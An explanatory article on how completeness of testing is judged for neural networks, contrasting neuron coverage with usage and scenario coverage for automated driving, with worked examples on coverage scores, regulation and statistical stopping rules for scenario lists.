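# Test completeness for neural networks: covering every use and covering every neuron

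## Tests, coverage and what "complete" can mean

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking the results. Programmers have argued since at least the 1960s about when those inputs are enough, which is the question of test completeness. Neural networks, the learned systems behind image recognition, driver assistance and chatbots, raised the question again because nobody writes down their rules, so nobody can check them by reading. Researchers have proposed two standards. Under usage coverage, a set of tests is complete when it has tried every way in which people will use the system. Neuron coverage instead requires the tests, taken together, to activate every neuron, one of the thousands or more small computing units in a network. A set of tests can do well on one standard and badly on the other, and much research since 2017 has examined whether high neuron coverage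 is any reason to trust a system in real use.

### Basic terms

A *test suite* is a set of test inputs together with an *oracle*, which is whatever judges each output. The oracle can be a label attached to the input beforehand, a rule, a person or a second system. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997), a survey of two decades of work on ordinary programs, distinguishes three terms: a *fault* is a defect in the software, an *error* is a defect in an output, and a *failure* is a run of the program that produces an error. A program can contain a fault for years without a failure if no one supplies an input that triggers it.

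"Fault" is hard to define for neural networks. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022) note in *Software Testing for Machine Learning* that wrong behaviour can come from mistakes in the training data as well as in the code. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) add in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that many studies count inputs the network gets wrong as faults, though these would be errors in the older vocabulary.

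*Black-box* testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs. *White-box* testing also uses its internals, which for an ordinary program are the source code and for a neural network are the numbers its neurons produce while computing an answer.

*Coverage* is a fraction. A *coverage criterion* is a rule that lists items for the tests to exercise, and

coverage = (listed items that at least one test exercises) ÷ (all listed items).

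Under statement coverage, the items are the program's statements, so a suite that runs 150 of 200 statements scores 75%. Under branch coverage, the items are the possible outcomes of each decision in the program. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between using such a score to measure how thorough the testing was and using it as a rule for when to stop. Any measure becomes a stopping rule once someone sets a pass mark. *Test adequacy* is the question of whether a suite that reaches the mark is good enough for its purpose. Answering it takes a separate argument, since both the list of items and the pass mark need to be justified.

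### How a network computes, and why code coverage misses it

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula whose parts stand in layers. The first layer holds the input, for example the 784 brightness values of a greyscale image 28 pixels wide and 28 high. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by its own *weights*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, so that the neuron's output is

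a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

This number is the neuron's *activation* for that input, and it feeds the neurons of the next layer. The last layer might hold ten scores, one for each digit, and the highest score is the network's answer. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes on a collection of examples. No programmer writes a rule for telling a 4 from a 9, and whatever separates them ends up spread across the weights.

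The code that carries out this arithmetic is short, and nearly all of it runs for every input, so line coverage is nearly useless as a measure of what the tests have tried. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore*. They found that for most of their networks, a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They then gave ten random inputs to each of fifteen networks, which handled handwritten digits, photographs, driving scenes and malware. Line coverage was 100% for every network, while neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% for a photograph classifier to 33.1% for a digit classifier.

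Pei and colleagues concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of thoroughness than code coverage. The experiment does show that code coverage is inadequate, since a measure that reaches its maximum at once can't be used to distinguish a poor test suite from a good one. But it doesn't show that neuron coverage measures thoroughness, because many quantities would have risen more slowly than line coverage on the same ten inputs, and a slow rise is no evidence that a quantity tracks anything a user would care about.

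### Four senses of "complete"

The simplest way for a test suite to be complete is to contain every possible input. For the small greyscale image above, each of the 784 pixels can take 256 values, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴ different images, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Testing every input is impractical even in far smaller cases. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) gives the example of a circuit at Dijkstra's university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. Testing all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

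Dijkstra concluded, first, that users wanted all of those multiplications to be right, even though the circuit would perform almost none of them in its lifetime, because they could not know in advance which few they would need. Second, because sampling a black box misses whole classes of critical cases, he thought the only hope was to open the box and use its structure. His remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence comes from this passage. By structure, he meant something a programmer designs so that people can reason about it. A trained network has some structure, but nobody designed it for people to understand.

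A more modest definition of "complete" replaces the impossible list with a manageable one and requires a test suite to exercise every item on it. Coverage criteria, including usage coverage and neuron coverage, use this definition. A score of 100% is always relative to the list. It doesn't reflect anything the list omits, and an item counts as covered after one test, however much its behaviour can vary. For example, a statement that divides 100 by x is covered by a run with x = 5, but it still crashes when x = 0. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) showed by example in *Toward a Theory of Test Data Selection* that testing all statements, all decisions or even all paths through a program is not usually enough.

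Completeness can also be a matter of probability: the chance that the next input reveals something new has fallen below some bound. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the idea from ecology. An ecologist who samples insects in a rain forest never sees every species, but can estimate the chance that the next insect belongs to one not yet seen. The classic estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is

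U ≈ f₁ ÷ n,

where n is the number of individuals sampled and f₁ is the number of species that turned up exactly once. In testing, an individual is an input and a species is a kind of behaviour, such as a path through the program. If a million inputs have produced twenty paths seen only once, the next input has roughly a 0.002% chance of taking an unseen path. Where testers can recognise a security hole when an input triggers one, and none has appeared, U also limits the chance that the next input exposes one. A client might demand that this chance be below one in a hundred million.

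This differs from the share of a list. Böhme cites an estimate of 8.7 million species on Earth, of which biologists have described 14%. A sample that misses most species can still include the species of nearly every individual, if the missing ones are rare enough. To test the estimators, Böhme ran a widely used automatic testing tool on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found reasonably low bias, which shrank as the tests accumulated. The bound's weakness is that it applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If the people who use a system send it a different mixture, a tiny U in the laboratory provides very little information about those inputs. A claim about use requires an *operational profile*, an account of how often each kind of use occurs in practice, and tests that follow it.

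The strongest sense of "complete" is a mathematical proof that the network behaves correctly on every input in some region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between tools that attempt such proofs. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The property is a condition on the inputs and a condition that the outputs must then meet. A typical property takes one image of a digit and requires the network to give the same digit when every pixel can vary by a small amount. The tool must prove the property or find a counterexample within the time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, works through the network calculating lower and upper bounds on the neurons' values over the whole region at once. If the bounds on the final scores are too loose to decide whether the property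 holds, it splits the problem into cases and tightens the bounds in each.

If each pixel may move by one grey level up or down, one such proof covers up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10³⁷⁴, which is far more than testing could ever cover. That is still only roughly one part in 10¹⁵¹⁴ of all possible images. Large networks are also harder to verify. Marijan and Gotlieb described Reluplex, an early tool of this kind, as limited to small networks, and noted that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast as neurons are added. The field has since advanced, and the benchmarks for the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition included one built on VGG-16, a sizeable image classifier. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

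Even with unlimited computing power, someone has to write the property down as a formula. That is easy for "give the same digit when the pixels change slightly" but not for "recognise pedestrians".

### Coverage without correctness

Coverage is calculated without using the outputs. A test suite with no oracle, whose results nobody checks, gets the same coverage figure as it would if experts checked every result. Zhu and colleagues write that for ordinary programs, somebody must check the outputs, but the measurement of adequacy does not depend on what the check finds.

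Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, proved that requiring a program to pass its tests does not give a workable definition of test adequacy. Suppose that a suite is adequate only if the program passes every test in it, and that adding tests to an adequate suite leaves it adequate. If a program with an adequate suite failed on some other input, adding that input would produce a suite that must still be adequate but contains a test the program fails, which contradicts the definition. A program with even one fault could therefore never count as adequately tested, however long anyone tested it. Weyuker concluded that the definition should not require correctness.

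Goodenough and Gerhart looked for criteria under which passing the tests would imply that the program had no errors, and found that two conditions together would be enough. A criterion is *reliable* if a program that passes one suite satisfying it passes every other such suite. It is *valid* if, for any error in the program, at least one satisfying suite reveals it. When a criterion meets both conditions, a program that passes a satisfying suite has no errors, because any error would make it fail some satisfying suite and therefore all of them. But, as Zhu and colleagues recount, no computable criterion meets both conditions, and researchers soon turned to approximations. The coverage criteria now used for networks descend from those approximations, so passing a suite with a full score on one of them does not guarantee that a network has no errors.

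An oracle is hard to obtain for neural networks, because most of their tasks have no formula for the right answer and human labelling is slow. One substitute is to run several systems built for the same task on the same input. If three steer left and one steers right, at least one is wrong. Pei and colleagues used this method, which misses any mistake that all the systems share. Another substitute is *metamorphic testing*, which changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, slightly darkening a photograph of a road should not change the steering. Both techniques check only consistency, so a network that makes the same steering mistake in bright and dark pictures will pass the metamorphic test.

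### What a coverage criterion needs

Some properties are so basic that a measure without them hardly deserves the name of coverage. Kim and colleagues insist on three:

- Coverage never falls when testers add tests.
- It does not depend on the order in which they run them.
- It has a known maximum, so that they can tell how far they still have to go.

Their example of what goes wrong is NLC, a measure Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that scores a test suite by how widely the neurons' activations vary. For a single neuron, the score is just the variance. Two tests that give activations of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100. Adding two more tests, with activations of +5 and −5, lowers the variance to 62.5, so the score falls by more than a third even though no test was removed.

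Yuan and colleagues had suggested ignoring any test that does not raise the score. That breaks the second property, because the score then depends on the order of the tests. If the ±10 tests run first, the ±5 tests add nothing and the result is 100. If the ±5 tests run first, the score goes to 25, then to 62.5 when the ±10 tests are added. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that a change of order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers cannot use any value of it as a signal to stop. Criteria that count discrete items avoid these problems. Once a test has pushed a neuron past a fixed threshold, that neuron stays covered whatever tests come later. This is a merit of plain neuron coverage, though a purely formal one.

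Weyuker had stated the first of these properties as an axiom, along with others that still matter. A suite with no tests must not count as adequate. At least some programs must be adequately testable without trying every input. Every program must also have an adequate suite. Many familiar criteria fail this last requirement because programs can contain branches that no input reaches, and no algorithm can find all such branches. A tester stuck at 80% branch coverage therefore cannot be sure how many of the remaining branches, if any, can be reached. Similarly, when some neurons in a network have not activated in any test, a tester cannot be sure whether any input would activate them.

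### Uses and neurons under one heading

The list of items to test can come from how people will use a system or from what is inside it. Weyuker considered a text-formatting program whose makers expect only secretaries to use it, for letters and reports. She thought testers could not go lightly on the features that secretaries never touch and still call the program adequately tested. Features that nobody was expected to use tend to get used anyway, and a manager might give the same "adequately tested" program to programmers the next year. In her view, testing against a narrower use is legitimate only if the specification states the restriction and the users know of it. This is a serious argument for looking at the program as well as its expected users, but it relies on each feature of a text formatter having code and an entry in the specification. Nobody has shown that every neuron in a network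 corresponds to a feature in that way.

*Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) reviews 83 papers from 2011 to 2018 on neural networks that control things like cars and aircraft. Zhang and Li sorted the papers by aim, and one of their five themes, "measuring and ensuring test completeness", contained seven papers. They described black-box testing as checking whether the tests cover all possible usage scenarios, and white-box testing as checking whether they cover every neuron. One of the seven papers offered a language for describing driving scenarios, and several others built on neuron coverage. The theme groups the two kinds of testing by a common aim, but Zhang and Li did not argue that success at either would bring success at the other.

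They then compared the literature with IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems. The standard does not recommend AI techniques, so they took the properties it calls for in any safety-critical software and checked which of them the papers helped to achieve. They placed the neuron-based work under the completeness of module testing, where the field still had no comprehensive criteria for judging whether testing was adequate, and the generated test cases did not resemble real-world ones closely enough. They placed the scenario language under other properties and noted that such work was limited to specific models, tasks or network sizes and that automatically generated cases might be biased. Proof was not a workable alternative at the time, since one of the methods they reviewed could handle only networks of three layers with at most 64 inputs.

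Industry, meanwhile, still mostly tested without looking inside the network. Zhang and Li concluded from safety reports published by Waymo, General Motors and Baidu in 2018 that the leading way to test a self-driving car was still to drive it on closed courses and real roads and watch what it did.

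## Usage coverage: testing every way a system will be used

Usage coverage judges a test suite by the situations it contains, without any access to the network inside the system. Testers state where and how people will use the system, divide that domain into kinds of use, and count:

usage coverage = (kinds of use with at least one test) ÷ (all kinds of use on the list).

The score depends heavily on the division. A developer who divides driving into "motorways" and "other roads" can reach 100% with two tests.

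This kind of testing is most developed in automated driving, partly because the alternative, driving until the statistics are convincing, takes too long. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that demonstrating a self-driving car's safety this way would take more than 11 billion miles. Random driving also misses rare road layouts. The ten built-in maps of CARLA, a popular driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total, so a randomly chosen route seldom includes one.

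### Domains, types and frequencies

The domain of use for a driving system is its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include kinds of road, weather, times of day and the presence of certain traffic. The makers declare this domain, but customers may drive the car outside it. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, distinguish the domain from the conditions a car actually meets, and leave measuring the gap to future research.

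Within the domain, testers list scenario types. A *scenario type* is a class of situations, such as a cut-in, where another car changes lane and becomes the vehicle in front. A *scenario instance* is one concrete case, with every speed, distance and road condition fixed. The number of possible instances is practically infinite, so no test suite could cover a meaningful share of them. The number of types can be small enough to count, so the score has a known maximum. De Gelder and colleagues note that kilometres driven and failures found have no such maximum.

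An *operational profile* adds how often each type occurs, which can change the coverage score a lot. De Gelder and colleagues counted 237,497 instances of ten scenario types in HighD, a set of drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving on German motorways. Following a car that holds its speed accounts for 43% of them, and merging into an occupied lane for 0.3%. A test suite that covers only the five most common types (following a car that cruises, speeds up or slows down, overtaking, and being overtaken) has a plain coverage of 50%. If each type counts in proportion to its frequency, coverage is 94%, even though the suite has no test of a cut-in, a lane change or a merge. If testers judged a mistake in the five missing types to be fifty times as harmful and weighted each type by both frequency and harm, coverage would be 24%.

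The right weighting depends on the claim the tests should support. Weighting by frequency suits a claim about the typical trip, but tests for a safety claim must give weight to rare events that can kill people. Harm weights are the hardest to justify because testers must estimate them before they know how the system fails.

### Building the list

One way to build the list is to write it as a specification. In *Computer-Aided Design for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, O'Kelly, Abbas and Mangharam developed a formal language for describing driving scenarios and modelled the whole car, not just a component such as adaptive cruise control. Zhang and Li, who cover this language in their review, write that the scenarios then go to S-TaLiRo, a tool that uses a formal specification to generate and run tests.

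Several such languages now exist. The international standard, OpenSCENARIO, has two forms. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (2026) describes the older form as suited to replaying predictable trajectories, so a file is close to a single instance. In the newer form, an author describes what should happen, such as a cut-in, without scripting every movement. *VAST* (2026) describes another language, Scenic, in which a scenario is a probability distribution over scenes and a tool samples test cases from it. A Scenic program therefore defines both a type of scenario and how often each variant occurs. These languages make each item on the list precise and repeatable, but people still have to decide which items to write.

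A more mechanical method is to choose some factors and combine their values. Take four factors with three values each: weather (clear, rain, fog), road (motorway, country road, city street), traffic (light, moderate, heavy) and time of day (day, dusk, night). There are 3⁴ = 81 full combinations. A less demanding list contains only pairs of values, such as fog with night. Four factors form six pairs of factors, each with 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so this list has 54 items. Each test exercises six of them at once, and nine well-chosen tests are enough for all 54:

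| Test | Weather | Road | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | motorway | light | day |
| 2 | clear | country road | moderate | dusk |
| 3 | clear | city street | heavy | night |
| 4 | rain | motorway | moderate | night |
| 5 | rain | country road | heavy | day |
| 6 | rain | city street | light | dusk |
| 7 | fog | motorway | heavy | dusk |
| 8 | fog | country road | light | night |
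| 9 | fog | city street | moderate | day |

These tests cover 100% of the pairs but only 11% of the full combinations. For example, none of them covers driving on a foggy motorway at night. Testing pairs assumes that failures depend on only one or two factors at a time.

*Situation coverage* applies this idea to the starting configuration of a test. *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) lists the situations at a T-junction where the car under test meets one other vehicle. It lists 12 ways for the two paths to conflict, depending on where each vehicle starts and where it is going, and adds eight environmental factors, including fog density, rain and road friction, each divided into six levels. That makes 60 single values, 1,584 pairs of values, or 6⁸ × 12 = 20,155,392 full combinations. The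 test generator counted how often it had used each single value and favoured those it had used least. A hundred simulated runs can cover all 60 single values, but at most 0.0005% of the full combinations.

To test whether this helped to find faults, Tahir and Alexander put three faults into the car's vision software, one at a time. The first made the software ignore any vehicle it was less than 95% sure of, the second made it ignore vehicles that were not in the centre of the image, and the third made it react only to vehicles that were extremely close. They ran 100 simulations per fault and subtracted the 30 crashes that happened without an added fault. Coverage-guided testing produced 28, 21 and 7 extra crashes, compared with 39, 24 and 10 for random testing. Tahir and Alexander call the results similar, and chance could explain differences of this size in 100 runs, but the experiment provides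 no evidence that situation coverage finds more faults. It was better for diagnosis, because it ran each of the 12 conflicts often enough to give a more useful estimate of its failure rate. Random testing tried some conflicts so rarely that their failure rates were unreliable, with a few at 100%.

Some combinations of factors can also be impossible, such as heavy rain from a cloudless sky. These keep the coverage score below 100%, as unreachable branches do in an ordinary program.

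A list can also come from recorded driving. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses 95 kinds of conflict, including 17 rear-end and four head-on, from SHRP2, a large study of how people drive. The system uses sensor data to pick out clips of about ten seconds in which something notable happens, and people mark which conflicts each clip contains. A large vision-language model, trained further on those labels, then labels more clips. A small model learns to reproduce the labels from data that the car's own software has already computed, so labelling takes little enough computation to use on large collections. The small model can repeat the larger one's mistakes, and a wrong label can mark a conflict as covered when no clip contains it. The labels also record only that a car met a situation, not whether it handled the situation correctly.

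### Coverage of the domain and coverage of the data

Scenarios taken from recordings can fail to represent the domain, and they can also omit things the recordings contain. De Gelder and colleagues measure the first gap with "type I" coverage, which compares the scenarios with the domain, and the second with "type II" coverage, which compares them with the recorded data.

For coverage of the domain, they attach tags to each scenario instance. A tag marks a relevant aspect of the domain, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle alongside in the left lane. If N is the number of instances of a given scenario type that carry a given tag, then

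domain coverage = (sum of min(n, N) over all tag–type pairs) ÷ (n × number of tags × number of types).

Here n is the number of instances that testers want for each pair. The minimum prevents extra instances of common pairs from making up for missing instances of rare ones. With 18 tags and ten types, HighD had 180 pairs, each with at least ten instances, so coverage was 100% for n = 10. For n = 100, the counts give about 97%, because lane changes and merges were too rare to have 100 instances with every tag.

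The simplest measure of data coverage is the share of moments in the recordings that belong to at least one scenario. For HighD, this was about 75%, even though the same scenarios covered all of the chosen domain tags. In the other quarter, either no surrounding vehicle fitted any of the ten descriptions or there was no other vehicle at all.

Data coverage can also be complete while domain coverage is not. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two broad scenario types, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would include every moment of any recording, so data coverage would be 100%. But if the domain included city streets, recordings made only on motorways would have no scenarios tagged as city streets, and domain coverage would be incomplete. Improving one score can make the other harder to improve, since adding a rare scenario type accounts for more of the data but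 also creates new tag–type pairs to cover.

A scenario can also cover a moment without including the vehicle that matters most, so De Gelder and colleagues also measured the share of nearby vehicles that play a main part in at least one scenario. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, this share was 100% within 10 metres but lower within 15. In a traffic jam, the second vehicle ahead can be that close, and none of the ten scenario types gave it a role. A stricter version measures how much of the time a vehicle is nearby that it also spends in a scenario. This detects a vehicle that passes close by but enters a scenario only once it is far away.

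All these scores describe a collection of scenarios that testers can build tests from, so a company could reach 100% on every score before running any tests.

### Can one test represent its class?

Counting a scenario type as covered after one test makes sense if the system would do equally well on other instances of that type. Li and colleagues checked this assumption in simulation with eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning, and four were end-to-end AI systems.

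In each test, the car had to merge, change lane or cross a junction in conflict with another vehicle that had priority. The other vehicle approached at the speed limit from some distance, and a stationary vehicle stood some way beyond the point of conflict. Increasing either distance makes the task easier, because any manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. An autopilot that passes a hard case should therefore pass all the easier ones, but five of the eight passed some hard cases and failed easier ones. Apollo, a modular system, failed this way in 3.9% of its lane-change tests, and the four AI systems did so in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests in one or two kinds of scenario.

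At a rate of 3.9%, a single randomly chosen test has a 96% chance of missing the problem, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 76 tests. Other failures were far more common. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the autopilots misjudged whether they could get across first in 47.5% to 71.5% of test cases. Even there, an autopilot could pass one test by luck, and the type would be counted as covered. Li and colleagues concentrated their tests near the limit of what the car could safely do, so these are not everyday failure rates. The autopilots were also open systems in a simulator, and commercial ones may behave more consistently.

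The results also depended on where a test began. Li and colleagues measured how far Apollo and Autoware travelled while braking from 27.5 metres per second to a stop. When the test began at that speed, they needed about 26 and 22 metres more, respectively, than when it began at 30 and the car slowed through 27.5. The CARLA simulator's own autopilot crossed a junction safely in one test, but crashed when a new test began from a position and speed it had passed through in the first. Seven of the eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when braking, and all eight when accelerating.

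Some tests are also too easy to be useful evidence. Suppose two cars approach a merge at the same speed and can collide only while both are within 5 metres of the merge point. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they will not collide even if the car under test ignores the other one. Passing this test is therefore no evidence that the car can merge, even though the test counts towards coverage of merging.

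A single test can still be useful. Three of the autopilots never failed an easier case after passing a harder one, and a pass can support a broader conclusion when engineers have established how a system behaves between tests. For example, if a car that starts braking at a higher speed is always going at least as fast after the same distance as one that starts slower, then a successful stop from the higher speed also covers lower speeds. Li and colleagues worked out how a few tests could cover a large range of cases under such conditions. They argue that autopilots need to be designed to meet these conditions, and find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee this for end-to-end AI systems.

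### Classes that matter to the system

Even with many tests per class, the classes may be poorly chosen, because people divide scenarios by differences that matter to human drivers. Li and colleagues report that some autopilots passed a test and then failed when the same arrangement of vehicles was rotated on the map, with all distances and speeds unchanged. Few people would think to list a junction's compass direction as a driving condition. In another test, an AI system called LMDrive merged ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point. When Li and colleagues added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited, although the extra car didn't affect whether the original manoeuvre was safe.

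The opposite mistake is to count differences that do not matter. Li and colleagues describe a set of 330 generated scenarios, 52 of which ended in accidents. Only four of the accidents were distinct, and the other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect how the car should drive. A longer list of scenarios is therefore not necessarily more thorough. Whether a list includes everything it should is a separate problem.

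### What regulators require

Authorities certify a vehicle design before it goes on sale through a process called *type approval*. The rules include coverage of the operational design domain in the definition of a self-driving car. A UN regulation on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, states that only an automated driving system can manage all situations "reasonably expected" within its operational design domain without further input from the driver. This requirement is broad, but people can disagree about which situations are reasonably expected.

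In the EU, the main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which the European Commission amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). According to the introduction on EUR-Lex, the rules are meant partly to set parameters for relevant traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses them. Authorities thus assess the manufacturer's reasoning about scenarios as well as the test results.

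A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they include a shared method for validating vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says this method is based on a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal behind one of the new instruments, which required the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The proposal also called for simulation, track tests and road tests, followed by monitoring once the cars are in use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that countries still have to put that instrument into effect through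 their own procedures.

Authorities can also run tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how to choose these tests, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. The scenarios would depend on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor could also consider the manufacturer's description of the system and its safety claims. Such tests are a spot check of the manufacturer's coverage. They are more independent when the assessor chooses scenarios from the operational design domain, because tests drawn only from the safety case would miss whatever the manufacturer had left out.

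## When a list of usage scenarios can be called complete

Nobody can check a list of driving scenarios against everything that happens on roads, because no complete record exists. Testers can only watch more driving and look for situations their list doesn't cover. If they find none for a long time, whatever the list lacks must be rare, at least on the roads they watched. Statistics can put numbers on "a long time" and "rare", but only under demanding assumptions.

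### Collecting every type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, turned this idea into a rule for when to stop. They used the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many football stickers someone must buy, one at a time and unseen, to own the whole set. Each scenario type is a sticker, and each recorded scenario is a purchase. The method runs as follows:

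1. Sort recorded driving into scenario types, which can come from experts or from a program that groups similar recordings, and count how often each type occurs.
2. Suppose that one more type exists that the recordings lack, and that each new scenario has probability p of belonging to it. Scale the other probabilities down so that they all still add up to 1.
3. Let a computer draw types at random with these probabilities until it has drawn every type at least once. Note how many draws that took, and repeat at least a thousand times.
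4. Find the number of draws, n, within which a chosen share c of these runs had finished, for example 95%.
5. Compare n with the number of scenarios in the recordings. If the recordings hold more than n and no new type has turned up, stop. Otherwise, record more driving.

One example is a set of 50,000 motorway scenarios of 45 types. For p = 0.0001 and c = 99%, the simulation gave n = 46,561, so the list passes. For p = 0.00001, it gave n = 512,982, so more scenarios would have to be recorded.

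The 99% in the first result is the chance that the recordings would have included a missing type with a frequency of 0.0001 or more, if one existed. Hauer and colleagues read it as a 99% probability that no such type exists. That reading is too strong, because the probability also depends on how often lists like this one are incomplete to begin with. If 99 in every 100 such lists lacked a type of that frequency, this list would still have about an even chance of lacking one after 46,561 scenarios with no new type.

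### A formula for the sample size

When the unseen type is much rarer than all the known ones, the simulation is unnecessary. Each scenario has probability 1 − p of not belonging to the unseen type, so the chance that n independent scenarios all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 1 − c and solving for n gives

n = ln(1/(1 − c)) ÷ p.

For 95% confidence the logarithm is almost exactly 3, so the rule of thumb is three divided by p. With p = 0.001, the formula gives 2,996 scenarios at 95% and 4,605 at 99%. Hauer and colleagues got these results from their simulations for the same p:

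| Distribution | Known types | n at 95% | n at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, 1,000 scenarios | 15 | 2,991 | 4,608 |
| Motorway, 50,000 scenarios | 45 | 3,001 | 4,594 |
| City, 1,000 scenarios | 6 | 3,063 | 4,634 |
| City, 50,000 scenarios | 30 | 46,007 | 62,250 |

Tripling the number of known types makes almost no difference on the motorway, because the collector has usually seen all the other types by the time the rarest one turns up. The six-type city figure is slightly higher because its rarest known type, at 0.0019, sometimes turns up last.

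The last row is far from the formula because that distribution has fifteen known types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. The chance of having seen all of k types that each have probability q is (1 − e^(−qn))ᵏ, so

n = −ln(1 − c^(1/k)) ÷ q.

Five types, each with a probability of 0.0001, would explain the result, because the formula then gives about 45,850 at 95% and 62,100 at 99%. With only one such type, it gives 29,957 at 95%. The figure is higher for five because all of them must appear.

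Nearly all of the wait for 46,000 scenarios is for types already on the list, which nobody needs to find again. The hypothetical new type, with probability 0.001, would still have a 95% chance of appearing within about 3,000 scenarios. But the many rare types already on the list suggest that other rare types may be missing, which is a reason to choose a smaller p.

For p = 0.00001, the simulated figures for both city distributions agree with the formula to within half a percent, but the motorway figures are about 11% too high. The known motorway types are much too common to explain the difference. An error in the simulation seems more likely than one in the formula. Hauer and colleagues invented three of the four distributions and based only the six-type one on real recordings, so their experiment tests the arithmetic but not whether any real list is complete.

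They also acknowledge that p is hard to choose in advance. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applies the method to categories of motorway scenario and states the result more carefully, saying that a large enough data set includes, with confidence c, every category more frequent than p. Any number of rarer categories can be missing, and these may not be rare in practice. Suppose that motorway driving supplies five scenarios per kilometre. A category with p = 0.0001 would then occur about once every 2,000 km, and a car that covers 15,000 km a year would meet it seven or eight times a year.

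### Kilometres without a collision

The same formula works for road tests, with kilometres in place of scenarios and a collision in place of the unseen type. In the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the car supplier Bosch uses German crash statistics to put the average distance between collisions at 3.85 million km. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car does at least as well requires 3 × 3.85, or about 11.5 million km without a collision (Burton gives 11.6 million). If one collision happens, the requirement rises to about 18.3 million km. Much larger estimates, such as the 6.61 billion km that Hauer and colleagues cite for German motorways, concern fatal accidents, which are far rarer.

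For comparison, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that all cars with testing permits in the state drove just over 9 million miles, or 14.5 million km, in the year to November 2025. One manufacturer would need about four fifths of that distance for a single version of its software. Burton adds that every change to the driving function or its environment means the distance must be driven again from zero.

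This approach has the advantage of needing no list, since ordinary driving supplies situations in their natural proportions. Li and colleagues object that distance is superficial evidence, because a car can follow another along a motorway for a very long way using one simple policy for avoiding collisions. They would instead count conflicts with other vehicles and record how each one ended. That is a good objection to treating distance as evidence of skill in difficult situations, but it does not undermine the narrower claim about the collision rate, provided the car keeps driving the same mixture of roads.

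### Clusters, sorting and place

The formula treats every recorded scenario as an independent draw, but real scenarios come in clusters that share a road, a day and a weather system. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic signals in one day. The cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. This had worked in smaller power cuts, but this time so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

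Those 7,000 crossings are a large sample of dark signals, but they cover only one large power cut. If a city has such an event on one day in 1,000, the formula gives 2,996 days, more than eight years, for a 95% chance of recording at least one, no matter how many scenarios the cars record each day. A list of situations for one car at one junction could include dark signals but omit the case where thousands of them go dark together.

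The sorting method also matters, because a new type is counted only if a person or program recognises it as new. Hauer and colleagues point out that their city data could never have produced a seventh type, because the researchers who made the dataset defined six types by hand and assigned the recordings to them. Automatic grouping avoids this problem, but the number of groups depends on how the program measures similarity. If a sorting procedure detects an unfamiliar type only one time in ten, the required sample is ten times as large. Recordings that fit no type on the list are another sign that it may be incomplete, but they do not show how many types are missing. De Gelder and colleagues left how to measure completeness, as opposed to coverage, to future research.

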